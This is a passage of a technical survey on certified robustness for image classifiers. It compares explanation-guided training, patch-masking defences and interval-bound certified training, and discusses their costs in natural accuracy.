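Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tried to measure the marked region separately from the core region, which contains the features the network should use. They used fragility, a measure from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) of how much the gradient can change when the picture changes. To calculate it for the marked region, the verifier lets the marked pixels vary within a range and uses intervals to bound the gradient at each one. The fragility is the average gap between the upper and lower bounds. Inverting the mask gives the fragility of the core region. Ghitu and colleagues divide the marked region's fragility by the core region's and look for a low ratio.

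Low fragility doesn't prove that a network ignores a region. If the output rises by 5 for every unit of shade, the gradient is always 5 and the fragility is zero, yet the network uses the shade. Wicker and colleagues found that, in the extreme case, training for low fragility produced a completely linear classifier. Fragility also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing every label's score by 100 divides the fragility by 100 without changing any predicted label. The ratio removes the scale problem but not the problem with steady responses.

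The method they propose, R4, changes the gradient penalty to

λ max ‖m⊙∇ₓf(x + m⊙ξ)‖,

where the maximum runs over all changes ξ up to a chosen size. The staircase would fail this test, because its gradient is large at the steps. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so there are three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and Adv-R4 searches for a bad one, so both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 computes an upper limit with IBP. As written, though, the formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x, which would let a steady response to the shade escape.

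Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then the fragility ratio. Decoy MNIST is MNIST with a square in the corner, and Decoy DERM adds coloured squares to skin pictures.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4%, 1.50 | 48.4%, 0.85 | 51.7%, 0.93 | 52.5%, 0.91 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4%, 0.57 | 68.3%, 0.99 | 63.0%, 0.84 | 64.8%, 0.97 |
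| IBP and gradient penalty | 88.1%, 0.54 | 70.1%, 0.79 | 70.9%, 0.94 | 76.0%, 0.90 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5%, 0.32 | 70.5%, 0.99 | 66.7%, 0.89 | 79.2%, 0.73 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7%, 0.02 | 78.1%, 0.003 | 71.5%, 0.84 | 82.3%, 0.91 |

Cert-R4 had the highest worst-group accuracy on every dataset except ISIC, where Rand-R4 reached 78.2%. On the two decoy datasets, its fragility ratio was far lower than any other method's. Some of that advantage may come from the measurement, since the fragility figures use the same kind of IBP bounds that Cert-R4 trains on, and networks trained with IBP tend to get their best results when measured with IBP.

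Elsewhere, the ratio predicts accuracy poorly. On Decoy DERM, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points while the ratio got slightly worse. On the leaf data, Adv-R4 had the lowest ratio, but Cert-R4 was more accurate.

### Networks that ignore too much

On ISIC, the gradient penalty had the lowest ratio of all the methods tested, just ahead of Cert-R4. The separate figures look very different.

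| Training | Fragility, marked region | Fragility, core region | Average accuracy over the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.423 | 0.45 | 82.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.00167 | 0.002 | 72.5% |
| Cert-R4 | 0.901 | 1.07 | 85.4% |

The penalty cut fragility more than two-hundredfold in both the marked and core regions. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network became insensitive to both regions and learned poorly from each. The network satisfied the constraint on the marked region without getting better at the task overall.

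However, their description is too strong. They cite worst-group accuracy as evidence of poor learning, but it rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, while average accuracy fell. A network that ignored everything would give every picture the same label and score 0% in at least one group. Smaller output scores could also explain part of the drop in fragility. When *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* tested the same penalty on ISIC, average accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

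That paper gives a clearer example, using a small set of ImageNet photographs with irrelevant regions marked. An ordinary network labelled 96.4% of the photographs correctly, and 87.5% after the researchers added noise to the marked regions. A network trained with the gradient penalty scored 88.3% and 82.2%. Noise lowered its accuracy by 6.1 points instead of 8.9, so it was less sensitive to the marked regions, but it was less accurate both with and without noise. The test set had only about 150 photographs, so the 8.1-point loss without noise amounts to about twelve of them. Combining the penalty with attacks worked much better, scoring 94.6% without noise and 93.8% with it.

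Certified training can fail in the same way. Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of layers in their networks for the two decoy datasets. Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy dropped quickly as they moved away from the design they had tuned it for, while fragility in the marked region stayed close to zero.

One remedy is to penalise the marked region's share of the response. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, do this for networks that classify graphs, sets of nodes joined by links. If sⱼ is the gradient at node j, they minimise

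(sum of sⱼ² over the irrelevant nodes) / (sum of sⱼ² over all nodes).

Shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves this fraction unchanged, so the network can't lower the penalty by responding less to everything. On a graph version of MNIST with coloured shortcuts, accuracy without the shortcut rose from 0.2% to 33.4% for one type of network but fell from 31.5% to 30.7% for another. The main results compare the method with ordinary training, so they don't show how much the division itself helped.

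Even a penalty on the gradient's share outside the object may change the gradients more than the network's behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this without certificates. It placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole picture. Penalising this share, or the gradient's mismatch with the object's outline, increased the share of the explanation inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points.

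Training on extra copies that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. When Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on pictures with only the object or only the shortcut, the extra copies gave the most reliable shift towards the object, especially with coloured squares and strongly matched backgrounds. This makes sense because a network can't lower its loss on such a copy by using a shortcut that isn't there. The copies helped less with the tint, which also covers the object. A certified penalty might change behaviour more than these gradient penalties did, but this experiment shows why researchers need to test the core features directly.

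### Missing and wrong annotations

Marking pictures takes time, but marking a few can be enough if the same shortcut appears throughout the data. In a toy dataset with two rules that both predicted the label, Ross and colleagues switched the network from one rule to the other by marking about 5% of the pictures. They needed only 50 pictures, or 0.2%, when every training batch included marked examples. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues used real photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They found that marking 10% of the pictures gave gains similar to marking all of them, while marking 1% worked less well.

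As Ghitu and colleagues removed annotations from Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its accuracy until none were left, while the gradient penalty and IBP quickly got worse. But they had also reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of annotations. When they held weight decay fixed, the number of annotations had almost no effect on most of the methods, while changing weight decay had a large effect. Much of the decline therefore probably came from the weaker weight decay. Weight decay doesn't distinguish between marked and unmarked pixels, so some of the success credited to the masks may have come from general smoothing. On Decoy DERM, the number of annotations mattered more.

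Ghitu and colleagues also tested R4 with wrong masks. Enlarged masks lowered accuracy the most, because they covered some of the features the network needed. Shifted or misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, particularly on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Masks that were too small had little effect. They advise engineers to prioritize the quality of masks over their number. With an enlarged mask, a valid certificate could prove that the network ignores part of the digit.

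The harm from a loose mask depends on the loss function. Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes around objects and compared two losses. One trains the network to respond evenly throughout the box, and it did worse with larger boxes because they contained more background. The other trains the network only to keep most of its response somewhere inside the box, and larger boxes hardly affected it.

A mask can also be accurate but incomplete. In ISIC, the masks mark only the patch, but the benign lesions with a patch also appear at a consistently smaller scale, which may make them easy to recognise even if the network ignores the patch. Ghitu and colleagues warn that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, suppressing some of them can make a network rely more on the others.

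## How much natural accuracy does certification cost?

A certified classifier has to give the same answer for many altered copies of a picture, and training a network to do this may make it misclassify more unaltered pictures. Training with image masks usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by a few percentage points at most, while training with interval bounds can lower it by twenty.

### The masking procedure and the tuning

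A masking defence can lose natural accuracy when the masking procedure overrides a correct answer from the base network, or when tuning makes the base network worse. Saxena and colleagues measured both effects on 2,000 clean images of German traffic signs, with masks built for a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The table shows natural accuracy.

| Network | Ordinary training, no defence | Ordinary training, with defence | Mask-aware training, no defence | Mask-aware training, with defence |
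|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 97.9% | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 97.9% | 93.7% |

For the small network, the procedure lowered natural accuracy by 4.1 points and tuning lowered it by a further 0.6. The 0.6-point drop is only 12 signs, so it may be due to chance. For ResNet-50, the procedure lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and tuning by 2.4.

For ResNet-50, how much of the accuracy loss comes from tuning and how much from the procedure depends on which is applied first. Tuning lowered the accuracy of the network alone by only 1.3 points, and adding the procedure to the tuned network lowered it by another 4.2. The procedure lowered accuracy more after tuning than before, even though the tuned network was much better at recognising masked signs.

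The second round of masks may explain this. An ordinary network's mistakes on masked signs probably vary from mask to mask, and the second round discards labels that vary. A tuned network is more consistent, perhaps even when it is wrong, in which case the procedure can accept the wrong label. Saxena and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet-50 only on masked signs, although their algorithm can leave some unmasked. Including unmasked signs might have reduced its 1.3-point drop in natural accuracy.

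### When tuning raises natural accuracy

In PatchCleanser, tuning usually had the opposite effect. Xiang and colleagues measured natural accuracy inside the defence before and after tuning with random squares.

| Pictures and patch size | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.1% → 81.6% | 83.6% → 83.9% | 79.6% → 79.4% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 99.4% → 99.6% | 99.3% → 99.6% | 98.6% → 99.3% |
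| Flowers-102, 2% | 93.9% → 96.9% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 92.4% → 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 94.3% → 97.8% | 97.9% → 98.7% | 95.6% → 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 85.1% → 88.2% | 91.5% → 92.7% | 83.0% → 85.6% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | 96.6% → 96.9% | 96.3% → 97.8% | 94.6% → 95.5% |

Tuning raised accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases and lowered it in one, by 0.2 points. For example, the ResNet labelled 98.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without the defence. The masking procedure lowered this to 94.3%, and tuning raised it to 97.8%. Tuning helps because a network that classifies masked pictures more accurately produces fewer wrong labels for the procedure to accept.

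It is unclear why tuning helped here but not on traffic signs. SVHN's digits are also in the middle of the image, and accuracy rose there, so the central position of a sign's decisive symbol can't be the whole reason. The two studies also used different training masks and numbers of epochs.

The procedure itself lowers natural accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, and larger masks lower it only a little more. With a ViT and a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues measured a natural accuracy of 83.8% with 36 masks and 82.7% with four much larger ones. Natural accuracy stayed above 80% even with masks built for a patch covering a quarter of the picture, but certified accuracy fell to 20.5%.

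### The price of harder masks

Greedy Cutout, which tunes on the mask pairs that cause the highest loss, lowers natural accuracy on ImageNet. Saha and colleagues compared it with random squares for three networks, three patch sizes and two sets of verification masks. Greedy Cutout had lower natural accuracy with the defence in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

Whether this loss of natural accuracy is worth accepting depends on the patch size. The table shows what the ViT gained and lost on ImageNet with 36 masks when Greedy Cutout replaced random squares.

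| Patch size | Change in natural accuracy | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 2% | −1.2 points | +1.9 points |
| 3% | −1.1 points | +4.2 points |

Against the smallest patch, the ViT lost more natural accuracy than it gained in certified accuracy. On the other datasets, natural accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. With a 2.4% patch, it changed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, fell by 0.3 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-100, and changed by −0.4 to +0.1 points on SVHN. On ImageNette with a 3% patch, no network's natural accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points.

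The loss of natural accuracy on ImageNet seems to come from searching for difficult masks, not from using the verifier's own masks. When Saha and colleagues tuned on random pairs of verification masks, accuracy was at least as high as with random squares in every comparison.

Lyu and colleagues tuned all their CertMask networks with random squares, so their results don't separate the effect of tuning from that of the procedure. Together, the two lowered natural accuracy only slightly. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, it fell from 84.8% without the defence to 84.5% with it for the ViT, and from 82.3% to 81.7% for the ResNet. For a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, the ViT and the ResNet lost 0.2 and 0.3 points.

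Natural accuracy depends on k, the number of masks covering each patch position. Against a 3% patch on ImageNet, the ViT's natural accuracy was 82.0% with k = 1 and 84.5% with k = 6. Lyu and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer masks per picture, but a larger k requires more masks by their own formula. CertMask's counting rule offers a better explanation. When the labels disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly k times. With k = 1, a single mistake on a clean picture can produce a wrong answer, while with k = 6 the same mistake would have to occur exactly six times. This would also explain why six identical sets of masks, which repeat each mistake six times, did no better than one set.

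Earlier patch defences lost far more natural accuracy. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard's best version had a natural accuracy of 54.6%, because each of its features depends on only a small part of the image. For a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, the interval-bound defence of Chiang and colleagues reached 47.8%, compared with 98.7% for PatchCleanser's ViT. Part of that gap exists because PatchCleanser can use a large network pretrained on ImageNet and the interval method can't. But for patches, most of the accuracy loss that once seemed to come with certification has turned out to be avoidable.

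### Why interval bounds cost more

Because IBP ignores how neurons depend on each other, training with it penalizes a network for output changes that can't happen, and the error can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose an attacker can change x by up to ε, and a layer computes 3x − 2x from two neurons that both equal x. The result can change by at most ε, but IBP's bound is 5ε. After three such layers, the bound is 125ε, while the true maximum is still ε.

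Training on IBP's loss narrows such intervals by shrinking weights and by avoiding weights of opposite sign that would cancel out. But a network needs weights of opposite sign to compare parts of a picture, for example to detect an edge, so these restrictions rule out useful calculations as well as those that only loosen the bounds.

Newer methods relax the restriction by mixing two losses. An attack finds one harmful change, so its loss is at most the true worst case, while IBP's loss is at least the true worst case. MTL-IBP minimises

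αL_IBP + (1 − α)L_attack.

If the attack gives a loss of 0.7 and IBP gives 3.0, the mixed loss is 1.85 at α = 0.5 and 0.723 at α = 0.01. Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and α = 0 gives adversarial training, which produces networks that have higher natural accuracy but that verifiers can hardly certify. SABR gets a similar range by computing IBP's bounds over a smaller or larger box around the attacked picture.

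Lowering α can raise certified accuracy as well as natural accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested eight values between 0.05 and 0.0005 for its own mixed loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, natural accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Above the α at which certified accuracy peaked, a stronger interval loss lowers natural accuracy without producing more certificates.

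### Current figures

The next table shows natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first four rows come from *CTBENCH*, which tuned each method within one shared library. The last two methods date from 2026 and use distillation, in which a network learns partly from the outputs of a teacher network. All six used the same type of seven-layer convolutional network. Natural accuracy here is that of the network alone.

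| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1% | 48.3%, 32.6% | 28.4%, 22.1% |
| SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 30.6%, 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 36.0%, 27.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6%, 64.4% | 55.2%, 35.1% | 43.9%, 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |

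In both distillation methods, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student to keep its last-hidden-layer features close to the teacher's, both for an attacked image and across IBP's intervals. CC-Dist adds this objective to CC-IBP, a mixed loss similar to MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, averaged over six runs, the addition raised natural accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 2.6 and 1.2 points. At ε = 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about one point, and certified accuracy hardly changed.

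AD-CERT, the method in the other distillation paper, replaces the attack loss in the mixture with a loss that trains the student to match, on an attacked picture, the probabilities the teacher gives for the clean one. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the true label's score and the others grows, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. If the teacher instead gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the target is a finite gap of log 9, or about 2.2, between the two scores.

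AD-CERT's students are still less accurate on clean images than their teachers, by 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 19.9 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 6.7 points on TinyImageNet and less than one point on MNIST. The teachers were trained adversarially, which also lowers clean accuracy, so the loss compared with ordinary training would probably be larger.

CC-Dist generally keeps more natural accuracy and AD-CERT certifies more images, but how they compare depends heavily on the set-up. When the AD-CERT study trained both methods in its own library at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist certified 59.8% of images, 5.4 points fewer than AD-CERT. In the published results, the gap is less than one point. The study used its own teachers and settings, and more tuning could help CC-Dist, according to the study.

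### Comparing whole curves

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that a single pair of natural and certified accuracies is a poor way to compare methods that can trade one for the other. MTL-IBP's original paper reported 80.1% natural and 63.2% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, while *CTBENCH* got 78.8% and 64.4% from the same method. Neither result is better on both measures. *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy alone, the original paper tuned for the sum of the two, and most other papers don't say what they tuned for.

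Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results in which neither natural nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They varied all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the weights of the losses, the strength of the attack, the size of ε in training and how fast it grows. A search algorithm used earlier results to choose the next settings. For every method and dataset, it ran 100 trials from each of three random starts, using fast verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. The researchers then checked the most promising networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

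The table shows one result from each new front, chosen for comparison with *CTBENCH*.

| Method, retuned | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3%, 60.9% | 52.5%, 34.4% | 30.8%, 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2%, 64.4% | 56.1%, 34.3% | 42.1%, 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |

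With better settings, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained 8.7 points of natural accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, so much of the drop in natural accuracy once attributed to the method came from poor settings. Later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which Kaulen and colleagues found was important for both CROWN-IBP and plain IBP.

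The curves also change the ranking of methods. At ε = 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR was best for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best combined curve, and the differences between them were modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on perturbations of this size has stalled since the first interval methods.

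Retuning can matter as much as a new training method. On TinyImageNet, a retuned MTL-IBP network had certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's and natural accuracy only 0.3 points lower. A retuned SABR network, with 40.6% natural and 28.9% certified accuracy, beat AD-CERT on both. CC-Dist still had the highest natural accuracy. These results come from different laboratories and verifiers, and nobody has yet mapped the distillation methods' full trade-off between natural and certified accuracy in the same way.

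### Tuning on the test pictures

Many of these results are too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings by their accuracy on the test pictures. Suppose 100 networks would each certify 60% of all possible pictures. On a test set of 10,000, chance moves each result by about half a point. If the networks' mistakes were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 1.2 points too high. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so choosing the best would inflate the result by less.

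Kaulen and colleagues followed the same practice in their main experiments to compare their results with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a random fifth of the training images and using the test images only at the end. The new curve was worse than the old one for every method at ε = 2/255, and almost always worse at ε = 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new images.

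The size of the drop appears only in curves. Some of it may come from training on fewer images, if the fifth set aside was taken from the training set. Comparisons between methods may still hold if every method was tuned the same way, but the gains from retuning in the table above are probably somewhat inflated too.

When test pictures are used to choose the network, the certificates stay valid, but the share of those pictures that have one is no longer a fair estimate of the share among other pictures. This is a different problem from overfitting to a verifier or its masks.

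### What better training may not recover

Some loss of natural accuracy can be unavoidable even with perfect training and an exact verifier. Suppose pictures are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Those between 0.45 and 0.55 are cats, the rest are dogs, and an attacker can move any picture by up to 0.1. A classifier that labels every clean picture correctly resists the attack only for dogs more than 0.1 away from the cats, which are 70% of all pictures. A classifier that always answers "dog" is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. Its natural accuracy is 10 points lower than the first classifier's, but its robust accuracy is 20 points higher. Any classifier that could be certified on some of the cats would lose certificates on a larger number of dogs.

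Zhang and Sun (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to real data in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero if the same picture can have more than one label, as a picture of a very blurred animal might. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring a picture's neighbours to share its label makes the classes overlap more, which raises this minimum error. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that certified accuracy can't exceed 67.49%. The best earlier result they cite is SABR's 62.84% at ε = 2/255.

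AD-CERT's 65.1% is already within 2.4 points of that limit. But the limit's accuracy depends on an estimate of how CIFAR-10's classes are distributed. The true distribution is unknown, and it is hard to estimate near the boundaries between classes, where it matters most. The definition of robustness is also strict, because it requires the network to give a picture its original label after every allowed change, even if the changed picture would really belong to another class.

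The AD-CERT results give a reason to doubt the exact figure. One network, trained at ε = 2/255 with distillation but without IBP, classified 73.6% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The Bayes error argument depends on the pictures, not the verifier, so its limit should apply to true robustness as well as certified robustness. Either AutoAttack missed a successful attack on at least 6% of the pictures, or the limit is too low. Verifiers can't settle this, because they certify almost no pictures for networks of this kind.

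The limit also applies to certified accuracy, so it doesn't directly explain the loss of natural accuracy. At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher had a natural accuracy of 88.7% and classified 72.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The student had a natural accuracy of 79.2% and certificates for 65.1% of images. Unless AutoAttack missed many successful attacks, much of the 9.5-point loss in natural accuracy comes from making robustness provable with today's methods rather than from robustness itself.

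At ε = 8/255, the methods in the tables all stay below 36% certified accuracy. SortNet, a different architecture whose output can never change by more than its input does, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% natural accuracy, compared with 35.8% and 53.7% for AD-CERT. The apparent ceiling is therefore a limit of ReLU networks or of the way researchers train them, not of the images.

Patches have a similar limit, although Zhang and Sun's figure doesn't apply to them. If a patch is large enough to cover the first digit on a speed-limit sign, an attacker can turn a picture of a 30 sign into an exact copy of a picture of an 80 sign. No classifier can then be validly certified as correct on both pictures. A classifier can still label both correctly when nobody attacks, so this limit lowers certified accuracy without requiring any loss of natural accuracy.
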